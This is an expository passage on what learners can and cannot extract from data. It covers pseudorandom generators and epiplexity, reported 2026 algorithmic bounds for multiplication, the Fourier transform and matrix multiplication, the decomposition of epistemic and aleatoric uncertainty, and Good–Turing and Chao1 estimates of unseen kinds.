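Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. Data may have a very short description that no computer could find within the age of the universe, and in practice such data are noise. Programmers routinely make such data with pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one that looks random. Jax, a software library for machine learning, generates random numbers by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

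A good generator has to withstand every test that runs in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Let *G* stretch a random seed *s* of *k* bits into *n* bits, and let *u* be a truly random string of *n* bits. For every such test *D*,

$$\left|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\right| < \text{negl}(k)$$

The term on the right shrinks faster than one divided by any power of *k*. The definition is equivalent to saying that no polynomial-time program, including a neural network, can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin flip. If the television static from the curiosity experiments came from a good generator, a network could train on it for years and still predict no better than chance, even though a short program determines every dot.

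How much computing power would change that depends on the length of the seed. A 40-bit seed has about a trillion possible values, so a computer that tries a trillion a second finds the right one in about a second and can then predict the static perfectly. With a 128-bit seed, the same computer would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and researchers believe in these mainly because no one has found a fast way to reverse the candidates. Even a widely trusted belief that something can't be computed quickly can turn out to be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis limits how quickly any algorithm can solve 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) recounts that people had long assumed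 the hypothesis was true until OpenAI disproved it in October 2026. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for a puzzle of size *n*. That still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result does not break pseudorandom generators.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose two measures that separate structure from noise for a learner with limited computing power. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the length of the program and the bits needed to specify the data with its help. Only programs that finish within a time limit *T* are eligible:

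$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

Here *X* is the data, |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and *P*(*X*) is the probability the program assigns to the data. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure a learner with that time limit can extract. The other term's value for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much remains unpredictable to the learner.

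The table gives rough values for strings of a million bits.

| Data | Time limit | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0s and 1s | Short | Almost none | Almost none |
| Fair coin flips | Any | Almost none | 1,000,000 bits |
| Generator output, 128-bit seed | Polynomial | Almost none | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Generator output, 128-bit seed | None | About the length of the generator | 128 bits |

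The last two rows describe the same data. Finzi and colleagues prove that polynomial-time learners can extract almost no structure from a good pseudorandom generator's output, which is nearly all noise to them. A learner with no time limit could work out the seed, so the only real uncertainty is the seed's 128 bits. A claim that the remainder is noise is therefore incomplete without a computing budget. Raising the budget can never lengthen the best total description, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one.

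More computing power can also change which structure is worth learning. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes, and shapes such as "gliders" emerge and move across the grid. A learner with unlimited time could simulate the rules exactly and would need nothing else. A learner with less time does better to learn which kinds of shapes occur and how they behave, and the program for this can be longer than the rules. Finzi and colleagues use this example to argue that a limited learner can find more structure in data than there is in the process that generated it.

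Nobody can search through all programs, so the two measures have to be estimated with neural networks. The simpler of the two methods uses the loss curve. A hypothetical sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each token using its network's current predictions, and then both networks train on that token. The worse the network predicted a token, the more bits it takes to send. The total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve. The part of this area above the final loss estimates how much the network learned, and the final loss estimates the noise per token.

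Suppose the loss averages 6 bits per token over the first million tokens, 4 over the next million and 3 over the following eight million. The area above the final loss is 3 million + 1 million, or 4 million bits of structure. If further training then lowers the loss to 2.5, the area for those same ten million tokens grows to 9 million bits, because half a bit per token that had counted as noise now counts as structure.

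The estimate therefore has the same weakness as learning curves, because it treats the latest loss as the lowest achievable within that budget. Finzi and colleagues reduce the problem by trying different model sizes and amounts of training data, and choosing the combination with the shortest total description for each budget. In their more rigorous method, a student network learns from data that a teacher network generates, and the gap between the two measures the information passed on. This method is harder to carry out but often ranks datasets similarly. Both methods consider only neural networks that someone has trained, so a better program could always exist within the same budget. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by more than 0.15 bits per token since GPT-4, so that much of what GPT-4 could not predict was not noise.

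### Closing a question in mathematics

Closure can be proved when a definition fixes the domain. The network that learned division on a 97-hour clock had a domain of 97 × 96 = 9,312 questions, excluding division by zero. An engineer can check them all, and if every answer is correct, this proves that the network has nothing left to learn about that task. A proof for an infinite domain needs an argument that covers every case at once.

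Research on fast algorithms includes both mistaken beliefs that a domain was closed and proofs that one was. Any working algorithm gives an upper bound on the computation a task requires, because it completes the task with that amount. A lower bound has to hold for every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. If the two bounds meet, no algorithm can do the task with less computation.

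Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. Around 1960 Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do substantially better, but Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student, soon found one. In Scientific American's example, the school method for 12 × 34 needs four products of single digits, 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method finds the sum of the middle two with one multiplication. It multiplies 1 + 2 by 3 + 4 to get 21, then subtracts the other two products, 3 and 8, to get 10. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408, from three multiplications instead of four. Repeating this on the parts of long numbers reduces the number of steps to about *n*^1.58.

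In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen reached *n* log *n* log log *n* and conjectured that *n* log *n* was possible. Martin Fürer came closer in 2007, and Harvey and van der Hoeven reached it in 2021 in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. These later improvements were tiny, since the whole gap between the 1971 result and *n* log *n* is a factor of log log *n*, which is about 5 for a number with a billion bits. This series of results looked like a learning curve levelling off at its floor, and researchers widely believed that *n* log *n* was optimal, but no one had proved a matching lower bound.

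On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats it. The new cost is

$$O\big(n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}\big), \qquad \varepsilon = 2^{-182}$$

For numbers with a trillion bits, the extra factor reduces the computation by about 6 parts in 10⁵⁵, which is useless in practice. But Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the improvement enormous. As *n* grows, any fixed positive power of log *n*, however small, eventually exceeds log log *n* by any factor. In this sense, the new step is far larger than all the steps since 1971 combined. A summary in *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) calls it probably the most shocking result in a release of more than 700 manuscripts. OpenAI's model used an average of about three hours of computing for each solution it found. The earlier lack of progress had reflected the limits of the search, but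 researchers had mistaken it for a limit on multiplication. Harvey proposes the name "exponent of integer multiplication" for the lowest power of log *n* that any algorithm can approach. The new algorithm shows that this exponent is less than 1 but doesn't determine its value.

For the Fourier transform, OpenAI found both bounds. This transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and the standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform or FFT, has needed about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples since 1965. The October release already contained a slightly faster algorithm, though Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, stresses that the gain is very theoretical. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the minimum is about *N* times the square root of log *N*. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains what the theorem covers. It concerns linear circuits,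 in which each gate takes two values already available and forms a weighted sum of them, and the cost is the number of gates. For some constants *c* and *C*, where *C* may depend on *δ*, the minimum number of gates satisfies

$$c\,N(\log N)^{1/2} \;\le\; \text{gates} \;\le\; C\,N(\log N)^{1/2+\delta}$$

for every *δ* above zero, however small. The upper bound comes from a new construction. It starts with a related transform, the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which is a product of about log *N* simple operators. When a circuit processes many inputs together, a polynomial predicts the result in almost every position, and its degree grows only like the square root of the number of operators. The circuit then repairs the few remaining positions separately.

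For the lower bound, OpenAI showed that if a linear circuit is small enough, the matrix it computes can be split into a part of low rank, meaning one with much repetition among its rows, and a part with few nonzero entries. The Fourier transform does not permit such a split unless the circuit has at least about *N* times the square root of log *N* gates. This argument rules out all smaller linear circuits without a search. A computer has checked the proofs of both bounds step by step in the language Lean.

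An older theorem shows how much such a result depends on the class of methods it covers. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that a linear circuit needs about *N* log *N* gates to compute the Fourier transform if no weight is larger than one in absolute value. Under that restriction, each new gate can at most double the largest determinant that can be formed from the values in the circuit. The Fourier transform has a determinant of size *N*^(*N*/2), so computing it takes at least (*N*/2) log₂ *N* gates. Morgenstern's theorem is still true, and within that class the FFT is optimal up to a constant factor. The new circuits get below this bound by using larger weights, so anyone who had taken the theorem as a limit on all linear circuits would have stopped looking too early.

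Experts can also expect more room for improvement than there is. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows like a power of *n*, and the power can't be lower than 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that OpenAI first found algorithms that come arbitrarily close to a power of 2.25 and then, in November, proved that none can go lower. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the lowest power is 2, but OpenAI's computer-checked proof rules this out for the arithmetic circuits it covers.

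The Fourier result settles the question only for gate counts. For a million samples, log *N* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the saving is at most a factor of four or five before allowing for the unknown constants. As Maier points out, moving data and accessing memory dominate the running time of real FFT programs, and the circuit model counts neither. An engineer can therefore still look for a faster Fourier transform on a phone.

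## Does a learner's own uncertainty reveal what it has missed?

Proofs like these are rare, so engineers often rely on a signal that is easier to obtain. Many systems estimate their own uncertainty with each prediction, and some divide it into an aleatoric part, due to chance, and an epistemic part, due to ignorance. If the email company could trust this division, low epistemic uncertainty would mean that its filter's 2% error rate was due only to noise, and high epistemic uncertainty would mean that the filter had more to learn.

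Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data" (Kendall and Gal, 2017). In June 2026, Robin Young proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition contradicts the standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty.

### A hidden bit that more data never reveals

Young's counterexample has two regions, 0 and 1. Before any data arrive, a fair coin flip sets a hidden bit. All the training examples come from region 0, where each label is a new coin flip, independent of the hidden bit. In region 1, the label always equals the hidden bit. The learner has to predict a label in region 1.

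A million examples from region 0 give the learner no information about the hidden bit, so its best prediction is still 50%. But one labelled example from region 1 reveals the bit, which determines every later answer in that region. Similarly, labels on English mail may carry no information about whether a certain Brazilian lottery is genuine, while a single labelled message from that lottery would settle it.

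Write *Y* for the label to be predicted, *D* for the data so far and *J* for the hidden bit. The standard measure splits the learner's uncertainty, or entropy *H*, like this:

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, mutual information, is how much the uncertainty would fall if someone revealed the hidden bit *J*. In the example, the total uncertainty is one bit, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Revealing *J* would remove all of it, so all of it counts as epistemic under this measure. But no amount of training data would remove any of it, so by the usual definition it isn't epistemic. It can't be aleatoric either, because nothing is left to chance once *J* is known.

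The contradiction disappears if the definition specifies which data the learner may collect. Let *I*ₙ be the epistemic uncertainty after *n* examples, *I*(same) the lowest level that further data from the same source could bring it to, and *I*(wider) the lowest level achievable with a wider choice of sources. Uncertainty then has three parts:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when *J* is known
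- sample-reducible uncertainty, *I*ₙ − *I*(same), which more data from the same source would remove
- mechanism-reducible uncertainty, *I*(same) − *I*(wider), which the learner can remove only by changing where its data come from.

Suppose the labels in region 1 match the hidden bit only 90% of the time. The total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 are now aleatoric, 0.368 are mechanism-reducible and none are sample-reducible. By Young's bounds, ten labelled examples from region 1 would reduce the mechanism-reducible part to at most 0.006 nats.

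In practice the boundary between the two reducible kinds is less sharp. If one training example in a million came from region 1, the learner could eventually learn the bit from more data from the same source. But Young's bounds imply that at least a quarter of the 0.368 nats would remain after 780,000 examples. A company with a fixed budget may therefore gain almost nothing from more of the same mail, even if it occasionally includes a Portuguese message.

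### Why trained networks agree

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is a group of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. If the networks give different answers for a case, engineers conclude that the training data don't determine the answer.

Young tested this on the noisy version of the example with ensembles of eight small networks. Each network received 12 coin flips from region 0 and had to predict a label in region 1. Training used many fresh copies of the problem, each with its own hidden bit. The ensembles' average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000, although the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.3681 nats throughout.

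The networks agreed because they had all learned the best available answer, a prediction of 50%. The hidden bit is 1 in half of the copies, so this prediction gives the lowest average loss, about 0.69. In an ensemble that represented the ignorance correctly, half the members would predict 90% and half would predict 10%. But each member would then have an average loss of about 1.20, so training pushes them all towards 50% and removes the disagreement that would have revealed the problem.

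Calibration checks don't detect this either. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases it assigns a 70% probability turn out positive. The networks predict 50% and the label is 1 half the time, so they pass. Recalibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, would leave their predictions unchanged.

Companies more often train an ensemble once on a fixed dataset, which makes the opposite error possible. Young analysed linear models with 60 weights that fit 20 examples exactly. Training changes only the combinations of weights that affect the answers on those examples, and leaves the rest at their random starting values. Doubling the spread of the starting weights quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions on a new case, while the true uncertainty stays the same. If the models in a spam filter's ensemble give different answers about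 Portuguese mail, the engineers' choice of starting weights may be part of the reason.

The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake on cases for which they have plenty of data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth on the right. The networks smoothed over the oscillations, and their noise estimates included the resulting errors. Because they all made the same errors, their disagreement stayed low. The ensemble therefore overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated the epistemic uncertainty where more could be learned.

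For language models, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much an ensemble can reveal. They start from an exact identity:

$$\bar{L} - E = (\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}}) + (L_{\text{ens}} - E)$$

Here *L̄* is the average loss of the members, *L*(ens) is the loss of their pooled prediction, and *E* is the irreducible loss. The first bracket is the improvement from pooling, which depends on how much the members disagree. The second is the error that remains after pooling, including mistakes that all the members share, and disagreement can't reveal it. Curves fitted to one family of open models imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the first bracket by about 31% and the second by about 42%. Disagreement among larger models would therefore reveal a larger share of what they have missed. The estimated growth of that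 share depends on the estimate of *E*, which is as uncertain here as for any learning curve.

An ensemble reveals less about what it has missed when its models share part of their training. To save computing time, engineers often train one model part of the way and then continue from it several times with the data in different orders. According to Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fitted formula, branching halfway through training removes about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent models would show, and branching with a tenth of the training left removes about 82%. But independent training doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an independently trained ensemble that predicts a robot's motion. At 100 steps ahead, intervals that should have contained the truth 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time, and would have had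 to be 5.2 times as wide to reach 68%.

Ensembles still work well for some purposes. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that they capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, which appears to be the largest component in its experiments. Disagreement between different language models can also expose confident mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, models disagreed significantly more about the wrong answers than the right ones. A contradiction between two models on a factual question shows that at least one has something to learn, but agreement doesn't show that neither does, because both may have missed the same thing.

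### Testing whether the source is the problem

Young also found a way to recognize mechanism-reducible uncertainty, but it works in only one direction. It depends on the surprising fact that new data can increase epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two coins have landed out of sight, and the task is to predict the second. Knowing the first would not help, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Then someone reveals whether the coins match. The second coin is still 50–50, so the total uncertainty is still one bit, but all of it is now epistemic because seeing the first coin would reveal the second.

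Data from a source that carries no information about the hidden factor can have this effect, but they can never reduce epistemic uncertainty. If it clearly falls as data accumulate, that refutes the hypothesis that the source is uninformative. Young's test compares average epistemic uncertainty after a few examples with the average after more, and rejects the hypothesis if the fall is too large to be sampling error. It rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

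Young tried the test on two sets of random curves, comparing the uncertainty after 2 examples with that after 24. In one set, the curves came in two types that were indistinguishable within the training range but differed outside it. The test correctly failed to reject the hypothesis in all ten runs. In the other set, the types also differed within the range, so the examples helped tell them apart. There, epistemic uncertainty fell by about 0.036 nats, more than the required 0.021, and the test rejected the hypothesis in all ten runs.

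If the epistemic uncertainty stays flat, however, engineers can't tell whether the source is uninformative or is reducing the uncertainty too slowly to detect, as when one example in a million comes from region 1. The test also needs an accurate value for the epistemic uncertainty. Young could calculate it because the experiment's designer had written the complete list of possible curves. For an ordinary network, engineers would need a trustworthy estimate, and ensembles don't provide one.

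Some researchers would object that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data of the same kind. Published definitions partly support them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) lists more representative data and more expressive models among the remedies, and gives the example of an English-trained model that needs text in other languages. Jiménez and colleagues also include changes to the model or the learning algorithm.

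Young accepts that many researchers would give this answer, but points to what they do in practice. Active learning programs, which choose the examples they will learn from, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more data from the usual source. Researchers validate uncertainty estimates by showing that the estimates shrink as the dataset grows, and at least one popular method builds this shrinkage into its formula. The reply is convincing about practice. Even under the broader definition, the email company can't tell from a single number for epistemic uncertainty whether to collect more English mail or look for mail in other languages.

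### Certain of the wrong hypothesis

In Young's example the learner had the right hypotheses but not the right data. A learner can also have plenty of data but no correct hypothesis, like the spam filter that allowed only two rates of spam for a sender, both wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a Bayesian learner allows only two possibilities, 60% and 90%, which it considers equally likely at first. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 60% are

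$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^{70} \left(\frac{0.4}{0.1}\right)^{30} \approx 540{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

The learner is again almost certain of a false hypothesis, so its epistemic uncertainty by the standard measure is close to zero.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved under general conditions that a misspecified Bayesian learner concentrates its belief near whichever available hypothesis is closest to the truth. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with a hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. For a true rate *p* and a hypothesis *q*,

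$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence from 70% is 0.022 nats per toss for the 60% hypothesis and 0.154 for the 90% one. The difference, 0.132, is the average amount each toss adds to the log odds in favour of 60%. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, those odds are more than 10⁵⁷ to 1. More data have made the learner more certain without bringing it any closer to 70%. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) contrasts this with a poorly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

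The speed of learning doesn't reveal the mistake either. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) measures a learner's extra loss relative to the best hypothesis in its class, and shows that in the worst case this loss is about the same whether or not the class contains the truth. A misspecified learner can therefore catch up with its best hypothesis as quickly as a well-specified one, and its learning curve can flatten in the same way. Misspecification is common in practice. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) argues that larger models keep improving because the processes that generate the data are more complex than the models people fit to them.

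The learner can expose the error by comparing the data with its own predictions instead of comparing its hypotheses with one another. It simulates new data from its current beliefs and checks whether the real data look typical of the simulations. Statisticians call this a predictive check, and *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025) traces the version used here to work by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984.

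| Tosses | Heads observed | Heads expected at 60% | Standard deviation | Chance of at least as many heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 60 | 4.9 | About 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 600 | 15.5 | About 1 in 30 billion |

At 100 tosses the evidence is weak. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time would produce 70 or more heads in about one experiment in 40, so a check with a strict threshold for rejection would let the hypothesis pass. At 1,000 tosses the excess of heads is about 6.5 standard deviations, and the 60% hypothesis is no longer believable. The extra tosses made the learner more certain, but its mistake would now be obvious to anyone who ran the check.

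*Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes explicit that a predictive check can detect only the kinds of misfit it measures. Suppose the learner also allows for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but the "coin" is really a machine that keeps repeating seven heads and three tails. Over 1,000 tosses it gives exactly the expected 700 heads, so a check that counts heads would miss the problem. A check on the longest run would reveal the machine, because 1,000 independent tosses at 70% would usually include a run of about 16 heads, and the machine never produces more than seven in a row.

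A failed check doesn't identify what is wrong. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the model may be unable to produce the data, or the program may have calculated its beliefs incorrectly. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) adds that failure gives little guidance on how to build a better model. Because the check uses only data the learner already has, it can't find a gap in the source. In Young's example, the region-0 labels look exactly like the coin flips the learner's model predicts.

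### Asking the same question twice

Two independent answers about the same item can separate chance from ignorance without a list of possible explanations. In the spam example, a fifth of newsletter readers mark what they receive as spam, and the filter gives every newsletter a 20% probability of being marked. Readers may differ in taste, in which case the text is no help. Or a fifth of the newsletters may be junk that everyone marks, in which case the filter has missed a usable clue. Both explanations predict the same 20% when each newsletter has one label, but they predict different results when two readers judge each newsletter independently.

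| Result for the two readers | If taste alone decides | If a fifth of newsletters are junk to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it as spam | 4% | 20% |
| Only one marks it | 32% | 0% |
| Neither marks it | 64% | 80% |

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) makes the same argument with doctors who judge X-rays. If a model gives 50% to a group of scans it can't tell apart, one label per scan can't show whether each scan is truly ambiguous, but a second independent opinion on each scan can.

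Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. If the model already knows the true probabilities, the first answer is no help. If it doesn't, the first answer is a clue, and a well-trained model will use it. Johnson and colleagues call this cheating and measure it as

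$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big]$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the model's probability for an answer, and *p*(*y* | *y*) is its probability for the same answer after seeing it once. Suppose the model gives a 20% probability that a reader will mark a newsletter as spam. If this depends only on the reader's taste, seeing one reader mark it as spam leaves the probability for the next reader at 20%, so *V* = 0. If some newsletters are junk to everyone and the rest to no one, the probability rises to 100%, and *V* = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For a model that predicts pairs of answers with calibrated probabilities, *V* equals the average squared gap between its probability and the true one.

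This is close to a test for sufficiency. If *V* is zero for all newsletters, their true probabilities are all 20%, and no rule based on the text can do better on newsletters from this source. The engineers don't have to search for such a rule or prove that no short program exists, but they do have to assume that the two answers are independent given the text. If the two readers are a couple who discuss their mail, their shared taste will look like a clue that the filter has missed.

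Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. An eight-network ensemble had a true average squared error of 0.053, but the disagreement among its networks gave an estimate of only 0.014. On a harder version with scrambled images, the ensemble's error rose to 0.148 while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The best pair-trained model's estimate rose with its error, from 0.054 on the original task to 0.153 on the harder one, against true values of 0.052 and 0.150.

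They also trained a language model to make true statements about the digits of π, such as whether a digit is even. The model had not learned digit 2,506. When it was given the statement that this digit is six as a first answer, the probability it assigned to the same statement as the second answer was about four times the original. Filtering out statements whose probability rose a lot in this way left fewer false statements than several common methods, or about as few. Some malformed sentences still got absurd confidence values because the model's predictions for pairs were not perfectly calibrated.

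Ahdritz and colleagues later extended the method from pairs to any number of answers per question, which gives a fuller picture of how the true probabilities vary. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, study how many pairs it takes to check a model's uncertainty estimates for yes-or-no questions. They add a little random noise to the model's outputs, which makes the problem easier to analyse. The error of the check then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so making the check ten times as precise takes about a hundred times as many pairs. No method can do substantially better. The same pairs can also be used to correct the estimates.

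*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a different condition that uses only one label per case. Among cases for which a model gives the same whole distribution over possible probabilities, the average of that distribution must match how often the label is 1. This can catch errors that average out in ordinary calibration. But Young's trained networks would still pass, because they all predict 50% and the label is 1 half the time.

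Pairs are not always available. As Ahdritz and colleagues note, a patient's health outcome occurs only once, so nobody can draw a second independent outcome. The guarantees also cover only questions drawn from the same source as the training questions. In Young's example, pairs of labels from region 0 would correctly show that region 0 contains only noise, and *V* would be zero there, but the pairs would carry no information about region 1. Likewise, the email company could collect a second opinion on every English message and establish that only noise remains in its English mail, but its estimate for Portuguese mail would have no guarantee until it had pairs of labels for Portuguese messages too.

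## Can a learner estimate how much it has not yet seen?

The email company can ask for second opinions only on mail it already has, so it needs another way to estimate how much it has not received. The same problem arises when counting species, and the methods statisticians developed for ecologists apply to any learner that draws cases from a source and sorts them into kinds.

In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) recounts that he then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring. Corbet's counts of the species he had caught contain a good deal of information about the species he had not.

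### Kinds that turn up once

The most useful entry is the number of kinds seen exactly once. I. J. Good published the basic estimate in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, as Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues recount in *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). The missing mass is the probability that the next draw from a source will be of a kind not yet seen. If *f*₁ kinds appear exactly once among *n* draws, the Good–Turing estimate is

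$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

We can see why it works by removing any one draw from the sample and checking whether its kind appears among the others. If that kind appeared only once, it will be missing from the others, so the draw would have been new had it come last. This is true of *f*₁ of the *n* draws.

The argument doesn't use the number of kinds that exist or how common they are, but it does assume that the order of the draws doesn't matter. Strictly, it gives the missing mass for a sample one draw smaller. Lee and Böhme (2024) report in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the resulting bias is at most about 2/*n* and that the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. They also wrote a program that searches for better formulas for a given sample, and the formulas it found had about 20% less mean squared error than Good–Turing.

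The estimate can be useful even for tiny samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) ask a language model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Suppose the answers form four groups, two of which contain a single answer. The estimated missing mass is then 2/10, or 20%, so the four groups cover about 80% of what the model might answer, and a rough estimate of the total is 4/0.8, or five groups. Counting only the groups seen tends to underestimate the model's uncertainty. A correction based partly on this formula brought the uncertainty estimate closer to a reference value from 100 answers for all five models and all four sets of questions. But if all ten answers differ in meaning, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

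### Counting the missing kinds

Estimating how many kinds are missing is harder than estimating how often they will turn up. The usual formula is called Chao1, after Anne Chao, who published it in 1984. It also uses *f*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Suppose kind *i* turns up *λᵢ* times on average in a sample of this size. If the draws are independent and no single kind dominates, the expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are approximately

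$$F_0=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad F_1=\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad F_2=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives

$$F_0 \;\ge\; \frac{F_1^2}{2F_2}$$

Chao1 puts the observed counts *f*₁ and *f*₂ into the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when all kinds are equally common. When some are much rarer than others, more kinds are missing than the formula gives, so Chao1 estimates a minimum.

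Suppose the company's engineers sort 1,000 spam messages into 300 kinds of scam, of which 20 appear once and 10 appear twice. The missing mass is 20/1,000, or 2%, with a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points. Chao1 gives 20²/(2 × 10), or 20 unseen kinds. If those 20 kinds share the 2% equally, each makes up one message in 1,000, and another 1,000 messages would include about 13 of them.

Suppose 5,000 other kinds of scam never reach these customers, because they are written in Portuguese or sent only by text message.

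| | Without the 5,000 kinds | With the 5,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen in 1,000 draws | 300 | 300 |
| Seen once, seen twice | 20, 10 | 20, 10 |
| Estimated missing mass | 2% | 2% |
| Estimated unseen kinds | 20 | 20 |
| Actual unseen kinds, if Chao1 was right about the source | 20 | 5,020 |

The estimates stay the same, because the formulas use only counts from the source, which the extra kinds never affect. The 2% is still a correct forecast for the next message from these customers. But if all those scams belong to the filter's domain, the filter has processed fewer than 6% of the kinds there are. The estimates cover only what is missing from this batch of mail, not what the company's way of collecting mail leaves out.

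The estimate of the number of kinds can be badly wrong even within the source. Suppose one message in a million comes from a pool of a billion different scams. A sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them, so Chao1 still gives 20. The pool adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the missing mass, but it adds a billion unseen kinds. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the total number of kinds without an assumption about how rare they may be. Researchers usually assume that every kind has some known minimum probability, which amounts to assuming that the domain is not much larger than a given size.

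### Predicting further ahead

Fisher answered Corbet's question, and Good and Toulmin improved on the answer in 1956. If the future sample is *t* times as large as the past one, their estimate of the number of new kinds is

$$\hat{U}(t) = f_1 t - f_2 t^2 + f_3 t^3 - f_4 t^4 + \dots$$

For one more draw, *t* is 1/*n* and the formula gives almost exactly *f*₁/*n*, the Good–Turing estimate. For two more years of trapping, *t* is 1, and Corbet's table gives 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … + 6 = 75 new species.

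The formula is reliable up to *t* = 1, which doubles the total sample. Beyond that, the powers of *t* magnify random variation in the counts. For four more years of trapping, *t* is 2, and applying the formula to the 15 entries of Corbet's table gives an estimate of 8,388 new species, although the table lists only 435. Leaving out the last entry changes the estimate to −188,220.

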